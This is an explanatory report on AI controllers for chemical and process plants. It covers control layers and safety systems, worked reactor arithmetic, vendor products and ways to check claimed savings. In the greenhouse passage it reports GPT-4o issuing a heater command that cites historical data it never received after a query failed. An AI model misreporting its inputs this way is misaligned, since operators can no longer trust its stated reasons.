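# General-purpose AI controllers for industrial plants: what companies sell, and how to judge, stop and replace them safely

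## How an industrial plant is controlled and where an AI controller fits

A chemical plant or a refinery runs under several layers of control systems. In the lowest layer, simple automatic loops hold temperatures, pressures and flows at target values, correcting any deviation within seconds. Slower programs in the next layer set those targets, and planners above them decide what the plant makes. Operators in a control room watch all of this and can take over by hand. A separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, acts only when the process crosses a limit.

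An AI controller is software that has learned from data or experience and that chooses commands or targets for a plant or machine. The definition requires learning because the label "AI" is also applied to systems that do not learn. ABB's *PlantInsight* (2025), an article from the automation company, says that even James Watt's flyball governor, the pair of spinning weights that regulated a steam engine, could pass as a narrow form of AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, counts fixed logic routines and some safety systems as AI. A general AI controller is one that its maker sells as able to take on many plants or tasks without being rebuilt for each.

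### An example reactor

The layers are easier to follow on one invented plant. A reaction in a vessel gives off heat, and coolant carries the heat away through a valve that an AI controller can set anywhere from 0% (shut) to 100% (fully open). The reactor normally runs at 160 °C. The AI may not let it pass 170 °C, and an independent trip, meaning an automatic protective action, comes in at 180 °C. Each minute the temperature changes by

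**4 − 0.1u + w** degrees,

where u is the valve opening in percent. The 4 is the heat of the reaction. Every percent of opening takes away a tenth of a degree per minute. The last term, w, is a disturbance that nobody chose, such as warmer coolant or a richer feed, and it amounts to at most 1 degree per minute either way.

With no disturbance (w = 0), a valve opening of 40% holds the temperature steady, since 4 − 0.1 × 40 = 0. The reactor warms by 1 degree a minute at 30% and by 4 degrees a minute with the valve shut. It cools by 1 degree a minute at 50% and by 6 degrees a minute with the valve fully open. Holding the temperature steady takes an opening of 50% when the disturbance is +1 and 30% when it is −1.

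To keep the arithmetic easy, the equation leaves out an effect that occurs in real reactors. Heat speeds up most reactions, and a heat-producing reaction then releases heat faster. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes that heat-producing reactions tend to be unstable for this kind of reason.

### The loop that holds the setpoint

A thermometer measures the reactor. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value the loop tries to hold (here 160 °C), and moves the valve to close the gap. Then the thermometer measures again. Most loops of this kind use a rule with three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, or PID for short:

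**u = 40 + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)**

Here e is the error, the measured temperature minus 160. Textbooks usually subtract the other way round, but a cooling valve has to open as the temperature rises, so this order avoids a minus sign. The 40 is the valve's resting position, and the three K's are gains that an engineer tunes.

The proportional term responds to the current error. With Kp = 5, if the reactor is 2 degrees too hot, the term opens the valve 10 points further, to 50%. If w jumps to +1 and stays there, the valve has to stay at 50%. But the proportional term supplies the extra 10 points only while the reactor is 2 degrees too hot, so the temperature settles at 162 °C instead of returning to 160 °C.

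The integral term fixes this by adding up past error. With Ki = 1 (one point of opening for each degree-minute of accumulated error) and one correction a minute, the same disturbance pushes the temperature to about 161.5 °C after three minutes. The temperature is within half a degree of the setpoint by the ninth minute and then settles at 160 °C, because the accumulated error supplies the 10 points of opening even when the current error is zero.

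The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. With Kd = 2, it opens the valve 2 points further when the temperature is rising by a degree a minute, before much error has built up. The derivative term also amplifies noise in the thermometer, and engineers often leave it out.

Loops like this and the hardware they run on make up the basic control system, the ordinary automation that keeps the plant at its setpoints. The hardware ranges from a few relays to a distributed computer system that runs thousands of loops.

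### Planning several moves ahead

A PID loop reacts to error that it has already measured. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to work out a whole sequence of future moves. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, give the general form. For the example reactor it comes down to choosing the next N valve openings so as to minimise

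**Σ [ (T − 160)² + r·(u − 40)² ]**

over the next N minutes. The predicted temperatures have to obey the reactor equation, each opening has to lie between 0 and 100, and no predicted temperature may exceed 170 °C. The first part of the sum penalises distance from the setpoint and the second penalises heavy use of the valve, with r fixing the exchange rate between them. The controller carries out only the first move, measures again, and solves the whole problem afresh a minute later. A plan that starts to go wrong therefore lasts for one step.

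MPC adds almost nothing on a plant this simple. With a horizon of one minute and r = 0.01, the minimum is at u = 40 + 5e when no limit applies, which is the proportional rule above. MPC is more useful when a plant has several valves whose effects interfere with each other. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulates such a plant, a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Correcting the purity of one product upsets the purity of the other. Around the normal operating point, MPC beat PID in all five test scenarios, with a total error of 0.122 against 0.836 for PID.

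In the same simulations, Rosenthal's MPC used a linear model, a straight-line approximation that is good near one operating point. No single choice of penalty weights worked best both near that point and away from it. This is one place where machine learning could help. ABB points out that MPC does not require a linear model, so engineers can use a nonlinear one learned from plant records instead.

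### Where the setpoint comes from

In the scheme that Himmel and colleagues describe, real-time optimisation chooses the 160. It runs every few hours or days and looks for the steady operating point with the best economics, given current prices for raw materials and products. "Steady" is a constraint that nothing changes any more, which for the example reactor is 0 = 4 − 0.1u. Planning and scheduling sit above real-time optimisation and decide what the site will produce over longer periods.

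Each layer runs more slowly than the one below it so that the lower layer can settle before the upper one makes another change. Otherwise, the upper layer would be acting on incomplete results. In *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024), the pace of the coordinating layer depends on the slowest subsystem beneath it. The PID loop above needed about nine minutes to absorb a disturbance, so a program that moved its setpoint every two minutes would mostly be measuring the loop's own recovery.

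Operators work across these layers. They change setpoints, switch a loop to manual and position the valve themselves, and often run start-ups and shutdowns step by step from a written procedure. Alarms alert them when the process is leaving its normal range, and well-designed alarms do so early enough for them to respond.

### The safety system

A plant's safety system can have much the same parts as its control system, such as sensors, logic and valves, but engineers build it for a different purpose. According to HSE's *Functional safety*, they normally design basic control for flexible, complex operation and maximum production, and the safety system to detect a dangerous condition and bring the plant to a safe state. The standards call this system a safety instrumented system. A trip acts after the process has crossed a limit, like the one at 180 °C in the example. An interlock blocks a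 command that could lead to a dangerous condition, whether the command comes from an operator or from the control system. HSE also asks that a trip not normally reset itself, so that the plant does not start up again once the reading drops.

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that still works when the controller and the other safeguards have failed. The trip in the example is one, so it cannot use the AI's thermometer or depend on the AI's computer.

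A safe state is a condition in which the plant can stay without harm. Many machines are in a safe state when switched off. But the first edition of the international standard for the process industries, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), states that in some situations a safe state exists only while something continues to control the process. In the example reactor, if a power cut closes the cooling valve while the reaction continues, the temperature rises by 4 degrees a minute. Somebody has to design an action that brings the reactor to a safe state, such as stopping the feed, keeping the coolant running or injecting a chemical that halts the reaction.

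The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. HSE treats a function that cuts the risk by a factor of ten or less as below the scale. SIL 1 starts above that, and each higher level requires ten times more risk reduction, so a SIL 2 function must cut the risk more than a hundredfold. The hazard determines which grade a function needs. The grade applies to the complete function, for instance "at 180 °C, bring the reactor to a safe state", including the thermometer, the logic and the valve. Manufacturers quote SILs for single components, but HSE still expects proof that the whole function reaches its level.

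### Two kinds of AI that can do the controlling

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error toward a numerical reward. For the example reactor, a designer could use the negative of the sum that MPC minimises as the reward, so that a minute near 160 °C with little valve movement scores close to zero and any other minute scores lower. The learning program tries a valve opening, receives the next temperature and the reward, and adjusts itself so that openings that lead to a higher total reward over the long run become more likely. After many thousands of tries, it has a policy, which is a rule that turns a temperature reading into a valve opening.

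The program never needs the reactor equation, which makes it attractive where nobody can write the equation down, but it needs a great many tries. Himmel and colleagues point out that chemical processes are slow and that experiments on them reduce production, so in practice much of the learning has to happen in a simulator. Limits also work differently than in MPC, where the plan must keep the temperature within a bound of 170 °C, though the plan is only as good as the model. With a reward, reaching 171 °C only lowers the program's score, by an amount the designer chooses.

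Training can end before the controller starts running the plant, or the controller can keep learning from new experience while it runs the plant, which is called learning in service. Plants that work in batches have a middle option, in which the controller learns between batches and stays fixed during each one.

A language model is trained on large amounts of text and has usually had no training on the plant it is to control. To use one as a controller, engineers need a program that describes the situation in words and numbers (temperature 163 °C, setpoint 160 °C, valve at 40%), sends this to the model, and extracts a command from the reply. Rosenthal required replies in a strict format with two target values and a rationale, and sent back those that failed simple checks. CISA notes that the makers of language models usually build in some randomness, so the same reading can produce a different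 command the second time. This sets the models apart from everything else in this section, though engineers can turn the randomness down.

### Three points of attachment

Himmel and colleagues observe that machine learning can support or replace each control layer. This leaves three places to attach an AI controller, which differ in what happens to its output.

An AI controller can **advise the operator**, who then carries out its recommendation or ignores it. On the example reactor, the AI displays a message recommending that the valve be opened to 50%, and the valve doesn't move until the operator acts. HSE treats this as the normal use of expert systems, the rule-based AI of the time, in guidance written when parts of the basic safety standard were still drafts. The same guidance regards direct control by any learning system as "novel".

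The AI can **change setpoints**, which are the targets the basic control system pursues. If it sets a target of 158 °C, the PID loop moves the valve to reach that temperature, and it would do the same for 175 °C. Rosenthal attached a language model to the simulated column in this way. Every five minutes the model proposed two purity targets, a limiter restricted how fast they could change, and the control layer below operated the valves.

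**Moving valves directly.** The AI replaces the control loop. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a real greenhouse half a metre wide, equipped with a 100-watt heater and a fan. GPT-4o received the current, outside and target temperatures, and returned a heater setting and an on/off command for the fan. All versions of the controller followed the target temperature, though some swung above and below it. Access to past data or a predictive model changed how GPT-4o controlled the temperature more than it reduced the error. In one run, a database query failed and GPT-4o issued a heater command anyway, citing historical data it had never received, a mistake that matters little in a greenhouse this small.

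Software that only estimates a quantity falls outside these three. ABB describes learned models that estimate a product's viscosity between laboratory tests and pass the figure to an ordinary controller. These models do not choose commands or targets, so they are not AI controllers, although a wrong estimate can still make the ordinary controller move the valve incorrectly.

CISA sorts plant equipment into numbered levels, following the older Purdue model, and lists typical or potential uses of AI at each level.

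| Level | What sits there | In the example | AI uses that CISA lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, cooling valve | Source of data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PID loop | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one unit | The operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble |
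| 3 | Supervision of the site | The archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders and production plans | Language models and AI agents for office work, data analysis |

Nearly everything in the last column is a warning, a forecast or a recommendation. CISA places language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data that the plant has exported. Rosenthal's language model, which writes setpoints, is well below those levels, and the one in the greenhouse is at the lowest level.

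The AI in the example reactor also connects at the valve. It reads the temperature once a minute and sends a number between 0 and 100. That number sets the coolant flow unless engineers have put a command filter between the AI and the valve. A command filter is a checked program that alters or blocks unsafe commands.

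## Finding out what is being sold as a general AI controller

The clearest example of a general AI controller is the Adaptive Rational Core, or ARC. NNAISENSE (2022), a Swiss company that builds AI for industry, launched it in November 2022 as the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI) for manufacturing, logistics and "smart cities". AGI has no agreed definition, but most people mean a machine that can learn about as wide a range of tasks as a human. According to the company, ARC starts with little or no knowledge of a plant, learns while it works, and keeps a model of the plant that people can read. The company also says a customer could give ARC a new task at any time without the downtime of "offline re-training, verification, and redeployment".

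Buyers are glad to avoid the cost of retraining and redeployment. But verification establishes that the controller does what it should before it controls the plant, and whatever an engineer or inspector later says about its safety rests on that check. Without it, either ARC had another way to supply the assurance or the customer was getting less of it. Determining which requires looking at how the system was supposed to work.

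### Work on command

Two publications from the same year seem to explain the theory behind the product. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) outlines a system called Holon, and *The Road to General Intelligence* (Swan, Nivel and colleagues, 2022) describes it at book length. Bas Steunebrink was NNAISENSE's director of AGI, and four of the book's six authors worked at the company. NNAISENSE did not mention Holon at the launch, but it did use the paper's central phrase, "work on command".

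Steunebrink and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to perform work on command. A system has this ability if it can respond at any moment to a change of task, accept prohibitions as well as goals, and reuse what it learned on earlier tasks. In their example, a manager tells a machine that is assembling product X to stop at once, gives it a specification for product Y along with most of its old tools and a few new ones, and tells it to start making Y while avoiding certain defects.

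An ordinary reinforcement-learning controller cannot do it. If the example reactor's controller trained on a reward for staying near 160 °C, its policy contains the 160, and a manager who now wants 150 °C has to pay for more training. Swan and colleagues get round this by keeping what the user wants apart from what the system believes about the plant. The wants go into a list:

**G = { (S₁, T₁, R₁), (S₂, T₂, R₂), … }**

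Each entry has a condition S, a time interval T and a number R, which is positive for a goal and negative for a prohibition. For the reactor, the list might hold "between 159 and 161 °C, until 18:00, +1" and "above 170 °C, at any time, −100". Only the user may edit the list. The system stores its beliefs in a world model, which for the reactor would be something like its equation, and only the system edits that model. A fixed planning procedure uses the list and the model to work out what to do next. When the user changes the target range from 159–161 °C to 149–151 °C, the planner uses the existing world model to pursue the new goal, without any retraining.

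So far this is close to model predictive control, which also replans from a model every minute and accepts new setpoints. But ARC builds the model itself and keeps changing it during operation. It does no work if the model and the goal list are both empty, so Swan and colleagues expect the user to supply some minimal knowledge and then set easy goals before harder ones. On a live reactor, somebody has to decide how far the valve may move while the system is learning.

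### Repairing the model

The system continually predicts what the plant will do next. When a prediction fails, the system changes the part of its model that produced the error. Steunebrink and colleagues say this differs from adjusting a neural network's weights because the model consists of explicit rules that the system can inspect and recombine. In principle, a person could also read these rules.

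Suppose the reactor's model assumes that the temperature would rise 4 degrees per minute with the valve closed, and that each percent of valve opening removes 0.1 degrees per minute. With the valve at 50% and no disturbance, it predicts cooling of 1 degree per minute, but the thermometer shows no change. Two different changes to the model would fit this reading exactly. The valve may have partly clogged, so that each percent now removes only 0.08 degrees per minute (4 − 0.08 × 50 = 0), or the valve may be fine and a disturbance may be adding 1 degree per minute (4 − 5 + 1 = 0).

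The two explanations predict different cooling rates in an emergency, though. With the valve fully open, the clogged reactor cools by 4 degrees a minute and the disturbed one by 5. If the system attributes the change to a disturbance when the valve has actually clogged, it will overestimate how much cooling it has in reserve. Another reading at a different valve opening would help, but at 40% the predictions differ by only 0.2 degrees a minute, which a noisy thermometer can hide. An engineer who can read the model can see which repair the system chose, but can't tell from the model alone whether it was the right one.

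A repair can also clash with other rules. Swan and colleagues list this as an open research topic and suggest a procedure for making all the rules consistent again. They propose running it in the background because nobody can predict how long it will take. Until it finishes, the controller would be working from rules that may contradict one another.

### What the safety guarantee covers

ARC's makers offered a substitute for the missing verification step. In an undated notice for a talk on the technology, Steunebrink promised "static guarantees" about the system's operating limits, available to both human auditors and the system itself. Software would check the rules and work out which states of the plant the controller could bring about. If any of those states were forbidden, the controller would have to choose differently.

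The book says only that the system will never enter a forbidden region "to the best of its knowledge". A robot that has to stay upright may still fall over if it has no information about high winds. Swan and colleagues describe two ways to do the check. In one, the software temporarily assumes that its current rules are sound and computes everything that could follow from them. It repeats the computation whenever a rule changes, or less often if time is short. In the other, it runs a simulation forward, assuming the world stays the same in the meantime.

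Suppose the reactor is at 166 °C with its valve at 10%. The model allows for disturbances of up to +1, so the fastest possible warming is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 degrees a minute. According to the model, the reactor can reach 170 °C in the next minute but cannot pass it, so the check succeeds. If a new feedstock has produced a disturbance of +2, the temperature a minute later is 171 °C. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model does not include a disturbance that large.

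This is a real form of assurance, and most neural-network controllers offer nothing like it. It can't replace independent verification, because it takes the model as given and the model changes in service. The talk notice was also more cautious than the advertisement. Steunebrink described deployment in phases: modelling the process, advising, control, optimisation and, finally, free re-tasking.

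The design was also at an early stage. Steunebrink and colleagues call Holon "designed and implemented" but report no trial of it. Swan and colleagues describe their own engineering scheme as a minimal design whose full theory is still to come, and they leave open which language the system's rules should use.

NNAISENSE said that it was taking orders and working with select clients. It listed Samsung, Audi, Trumpf, EOS and Schott among its clients and investors but did not link any of them to ARC. A profile on the Swiss start-up directory startup.ch describes the firm's work for steel, glass and other industries as "custom solutions", roughly the opposite of one core for every plant. ACATIS, a German asset manager, later bought the company to help it manage investments (ACATIS, 2025). None of these documents names a plant that ran ARC.

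### Reinforcement learning, one plant at a time

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, promises less but has made more progress. In 2018, it and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology published a reinforcement-learning method called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). The same method can be used at different plants, but engineers train a new controller for each process.

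They start by choosing which readings the controller receives, which moves it can make, and what earns a reward. On the example reactor, the moves could be opening the valve by 5 points, leaving it alone, or closing it by 5 points. The program uses trials in a simulator to estimate how good each move is in each situation.

"Dynamic policy programming" refers to how the program then changes its behaviour. A simpler method would switch at once to whichever move looks best. That is risky when the estimates come from a few noisy trials, because one lucky result can overturn a policy that worked. FKDPP penalises the distance between the new policy and the old one, and this leads to the rule

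**new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated advantage)**

where η (eta) sets how bold each update is. Say the reactor is too hot and the three moves start out equally likely, at 33% each. The estimated advantages are +1 for opening the valve, 0 for leaving it and −1 for closing it. With η = 0.5, the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%. If the next batch of trials gives the same estimates, they become 67%, 24% and 9%. A move has to keep looking good before the controller relies on it.

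The kernel is a formula that measures how similar two situations are. The program will never try every move at every temperature, so it estimates the value of opening the valve at 163 °C mostly from what happened at 162 and 164 °C, and hardly at all from what happened at 150 °C. This reduces the number of trials needed, but the estimates are unreliable in situations far from any the simulator produced.

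The "factorial" part of FKDPP is for plants with many valves. Five valves with three moves each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and ten valves give 59,049. FKDPP keeps a separate policy for each valve, so five valves need 15 probabilities in a given situation and ten need 30. Each policy uses readings from the whole process, but selects its move independently of the moves selected for the other valves in the same step.

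Yokogawa says it checks the trained controller against records of past operation before connecting it. In early 2022, such a controller moved valves directly on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. It fully meets this report's definition of an AI controller and attaches at the lowest of the three points, but it is not a general one. A salesperson who calls the method general should have to state the price of the customer's next simulator.

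### Models pre-trained on plant data

In 2024 SUPCON, a Chinese automation company, launched a "time-series pre-trained transformer" called TPT, which it promotes for prediction, control and optimisation in many kinds of plant. The company is trying the method that worked for language models on plant records, training the model on a huge amount of data and then adapting it to a task.

According to *Dawn of Cognitive Manufacturing*, a business brief on the chipmaker AMD's website, language models learn from text that contains very little of what a plant runs on: many sensor readings changing together over time, equipment tags and control logic. The brief says that applying general-purpose models directly is often impractical, and that large models in remote data centres are a poor fit for plants where a late answer or an outage matters. AMD has a commercial interest in the point about data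 centres, because it sells chips for running models on site, but the point about training text doesn't depend on that interest.

A time-series model typically learns by predicting the next stretch of a record from the stretch before it. Training on many plants may help it predict a new one, because pumps, tanks and heat exchangers behave similarly everywhere. But a controller needs to know what a plant would do if somebody acted differently, which is harder than predicting what it will do.

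The example reactor shows how a model can predict perfectly on past records and still control the valve badly. Suppose that every record comes from a period when the proportional rule from the previous section ran the valve, u = 40 + 5e, where e is the number of degrees above 160 °C. At 164 °C, the records always show the valve at 60% and the reactor cooling by 2 degrees a minute. A model could learn either that opening the valve cools the reactor or that a hot reactor cools by itself, at half a degree a minute for every degree above 160 °C. Both explanations fit these records perfectly. If a model that learned the second one controlled the valve, it could shut it at 164 °C and expect the reactor to cool by 2 degrees over the next minute, but the reactor would warm by 4.

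More data of the same kind doesn't help, even from a thousand plants. It does help to have data in which somebody moved the valve for reasons unrelated to the temperature, such as deliberate test steps, or to use a model with the physics built in. A buyer can therefore learn less about a product of this type from the amount of training data than from where the deliberate valve moves in it came from.

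### Agents that act for the operator

Another group of products leaves the control loops unchanged and takes over part of the operator's work. These are usually "agents", programs built around an AI model that take steps toward a goal without a person directing each one.

Honeywell, one of the largest suppliers of plant control systems, started with a product that advises operators. According to NCNONLINE's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot*, Experion Operations Assistant collects site-specific knowledge, uses language models to analyse it together with live data, and warns operators of trouble before an alarm would sound. Chevron and TotalEnergies were among the companies that piloted it.

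Experion Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) introduced on 9 June 2026, includes the assistant. Honeywell says the platform also makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The company planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026.

The announcement does not say which decisions the software carries out by itself, or whether these change setpoints, move valves or only handle alarms. Those are very different products for an operator. Its one performance figure is that the platform made predictions 5 to 10 minutes before alarms on average. NCNONLINE gives the same figure for the pilots of the assistant, which only advises, so the figure is probably evidence of how early the software warns operators, not of how well it controls a plant. It also comes without a count of false warnings or missed alarms.

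How useful such a warning is depends on the fault. Suppose the reactor is at 160 °C and has an alarm at 165 °C. If warmer coolant adds a degree a minute while the valve stays at 40%, the temperature reaches the alarm in five minutes, so a five-minute warning means noticing the change as it begins. If the valve sticks shut, the temperature reaches the alarm in 75 seconds, so a five-minute warning would have to come from signs that the valve was about to fail. An average over many alarms can hide the fast ones, where an operator most needs help.

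The reference site is a petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, operated by Borouge. In January 2026, Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept with Honeywell in a live production environment, after trials in 2025. It described the gains in efficiency, downtime and cost as potential. It has not said how much of the complex the software covered, for how long, or how often an operator overruled it. In a June announcement, the head of Honeywell's process automation business spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but according to the same announcement, Borouge International was still working to demonstrate the technology's potential. A buyer should assume that the technology is still being demonstrated.

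Honeywell has been more open about Forge Cognition, a sister product for buildings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reports that it has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but that the company has not switched on the autonomous one. Suresh Venkatarayalu, the chief technology officer, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers will decide. He said he wouldn't deploy the agents without his control system in place. But the launch announcement says the agents can coordinate actions autonomously.

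The trial site was Nvidia's Voyager headquarters, which has about 900 pieces of equipment. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that 90% to 95% of the alarms in the building's security and access system were false, and that eight or nine people per shift were clearing them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's open language models on its own engineering knowledge to sort the alarms, and claims to have cut unnecessary alerts from the building management system by up to 90%. Sorting alarms is useful, but it doesn't involve controlling anything. The software may also classify a true alarm as false, and the percentage of alerts removed doesn't show how often that happened.

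### Products that sit close by

Siemens sells an Industrial Copilot, a language-model assistant that drafts and explains code for plant controllers. An engineer reviews and loads the code, so the AI influences the ordinary controller without running the plant. Emerson owns AspenTech, whose DMC3 software performs model predictive control of the kind described earlier and can use machine learning to help build its models. Project Prometheus, a start-up backed by Jeff Bezos, focuses mainly on AI for engineering design and manufacture.

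The term AGI also appears in robotics. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, includes a description of an "AI/AGI robot brain" that learns continually from feedback using a structured model of the world, without a language model or reinforcement learning. As described, it is very similar to ARC. Its developers compared its success rate with that of ACT, a well-known method for teaching robots by demonstration, on a task for a robot arm and gripper. ARC's makers published no such comparison with a strong rival. But success rates of this kind are a poor guide to performance in process plants, because an overheated reactor can't simply try again as a robot arm usually can after dropping an object.

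### Why plants are interested

Suppliers most often cite staffing as the reason to buy. Honeywell points to retiring operators and claims that its agents let less experienced people run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That may be true while the agents work, but if they fail, the plant has only its less experienced operators, and Honeywell also expects each of them to cover a wider area. A plant that buys for this reason should work out who would run it by hand.

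Energy is the next reason. At Voyager, the agents detected that heating in many zones ran to a fixed standard regardless of the outdoor temperature. Lichtenberg says Honeywell has identified a resulting saving of nearly 10% but has not yet achieved it. Once someone knows about a pattern like this, a one-line rule in the existing control system might capture much of the benefit. A customer can therefore buy a service that finds the waste without buying one that controls the equipment.

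ARC's selling point was reducing the cost of reconfiguration, which is the strongest case for a general controller. A factory that changes products every few months pays engineers to rebuild its automation each time, and loses production while they work. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that a conventionally trained network makes this worse because any large change requires retraining. A refinery that makes much the same products for years has far less to gain from a controller that can be given new tasks, but takes on the same risk.

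Despite the interest, these products are not yet widely used. AMD's brief describes manufacturing, utilities and energy as slower to adopt generative AI than software, finance and retail, and attributes this to the mismatch in data. The products above are consistent with this, since most only advise, and the one that has moved valves for weeks was trained for a single process.

### Questions for a seller

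A buyer can find out what a product controls by asking for a list of every setpoint, valve and switch the software has permission to change, with the range and speed allowed for each. The label "autonomous" is not enough, since Honeywell uses it both for a control room where agents act and for a building where the autonomous mode is off. If a mode exists but is disabled, the buyer also needs to know who can enable it and whether the supplier could do so in an update. The supplier should provide the same list for the reference site, because if the product only gave advice there, there is no record from that site of it controlling a plant.

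The next question is whether the controller learns in service. ARC was designed to, and every failed prediction could change it. In other products the learning is easy to miss. At Voyager, operators open the alarms that the software has sorted and mark whether they agree, which is meant to build their trust. If those marks also feed back into training, the software learns in service, however the vendor describes it. A buyer can usefully ask whether the program running next March will be identical to the one the plant accepted, and who has to sign if it isn't.

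Swan and colleagues offer a useful measure of generality: the inverse of what it costs to deploy and maintain a system across a range of tasks. A seller who calls a controller general should be able to say how many engineering hours the first plant took and how many the next, different plant took. If those were 2,000 and 1,800, the customer is buying a custom project. If the second figure was 100, the label "general" is meaningful, provided that the hours include building the simulator, collecting the data and checking the result. Any plant with two products can also run a test from their book. Operators switch the controller from the old task to the new one and back, then check whether it does the old task at least as well as before.

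## Checking the results claimed from running plants

Sellers of AI controllers often quote a percentage saved at another customer's plant. To judge that figure, a buyer needs to know what the AI controlled, for how long, what it replaced and who measured the result. Published reports seldom give all of this. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) advertises a 60% fall in an "error metric for controller quality" but does not name the plant, the metric, the previous controller or the length of the test, so a buyer cannot check the claim.

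### From Google's data centres to two chiller plants

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind first used an AI controller to cool Google's own data centres, and published an account in 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have been predictive. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe their own algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which is some evidence that the earlier controller did use reinforcement learning. Their trial is more useful to a buyer either way, because they explain how they measured its results.

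The AI ran two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the AI read 50 measurements and chose water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run, and the existing controllers carried out its choices. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. While the AI was running the plants, the team retrained it every day on the latest data, and about 5% of the time it tried a promising setting whose effect it could not yet predict well.

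The baseline was a rule-based controller from Trane, the building-controls company that took part, and engineers had retuned it for the trial. The AI and the rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. The team discarded the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's last decisions from affecting the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. The researchers note that the saving might be larger at a typical plant, where the rules haven't been retuned. They all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so the developers made these measurements themselves.

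The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near capacity and the AI has fewer options. A plant in a hot climate should therefore expect smaller savings. The reported average may also overstate the energy saved. Luo and colleagues weighted the differences by the hours spent in each condition, and if those differences were percentages, the average can exceed the share of energy saved. Suppose a plant spends half its hours drawing 100 kW, where the AI saves 20%, and half drawing 400 kW, where it saves 5%. The average saving is 12.5%, but total energy use falls by only 8%.

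The team also had the problem with plant records described in the previous section, this time on real equipment. The rule-based controller had mostly repeated the same settings, so early models predicted energy use without using the settings at all. Engineers noticed this only because they changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction changed as it should. They eventually trained the model only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had roughly ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

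### A distillation column and a gas plant

In 2022, Yokogawa's AI ran continuously for 35 days at a plant then owned by the chemical company JSR. It operated two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had set these valves by hand because neither PID loops nor more advanced control had coped with changes in the weather. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products met their specifications and that "basically, no human intervention was required", but it did not say how much energy was saved.

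After the AI had run the column for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) claimed that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. A footnote limits this claim to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumes. Yokogawa does not say which months of manual operation supplied the baseline, or whether the plant made as much product in them. Manual control is also a weak baseline because, as one of the plant's staff remarked, a person can't operate two valves at the same time. A plant whose column already runs automatically has no reason to expect a 40% saving.

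That remark comes from Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story that gives details missing from the press releases. During the 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The story does not mention whether they did. It also says that a new version of the AI, with "even higher stability", took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement listed as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after such a shutdown. Both statements may be true, if the old model would have worked and the engineers improved it anyway. But the second version would then have produced most of the year's results, so a buyer who hears about a year of stable operation should ask which version ran when.

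The largest recent case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several of Yokogawa's AI controllers directly run the process that removes acid gases. A solution of amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off. Yokogawa (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and around 5% in power. It calls these initial results and says that a detailed evaluation is under way. It does not give the baseline or the number of days over which the savings were measured.

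The savings in amine and steam may largely be one saving. If "usage" means the amount of solution in circulation, circulating less of it also reduces the steam needed to heat it. Incoming gas that contains less acid gas also needs less amine, whether or not an AI controls the plant. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article, repeats the figures as "measurable efficiency gains". Yokogawa claimed only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but the article credits it with "the robustness required for mission-critical energy applications".

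### Data centres that trained from records and simulators

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from recorded data, without letting it experiment on the plant. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method in a large commercial data centre. Their controller set the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit, or 22 settings in a room with 11 units. They report that it cut cooling energy by 14–21% over 2,000 hours of short and long experiments, without breaching any safety or operating limit. Four of the authors work for the data-centre company Global Data Solutions.

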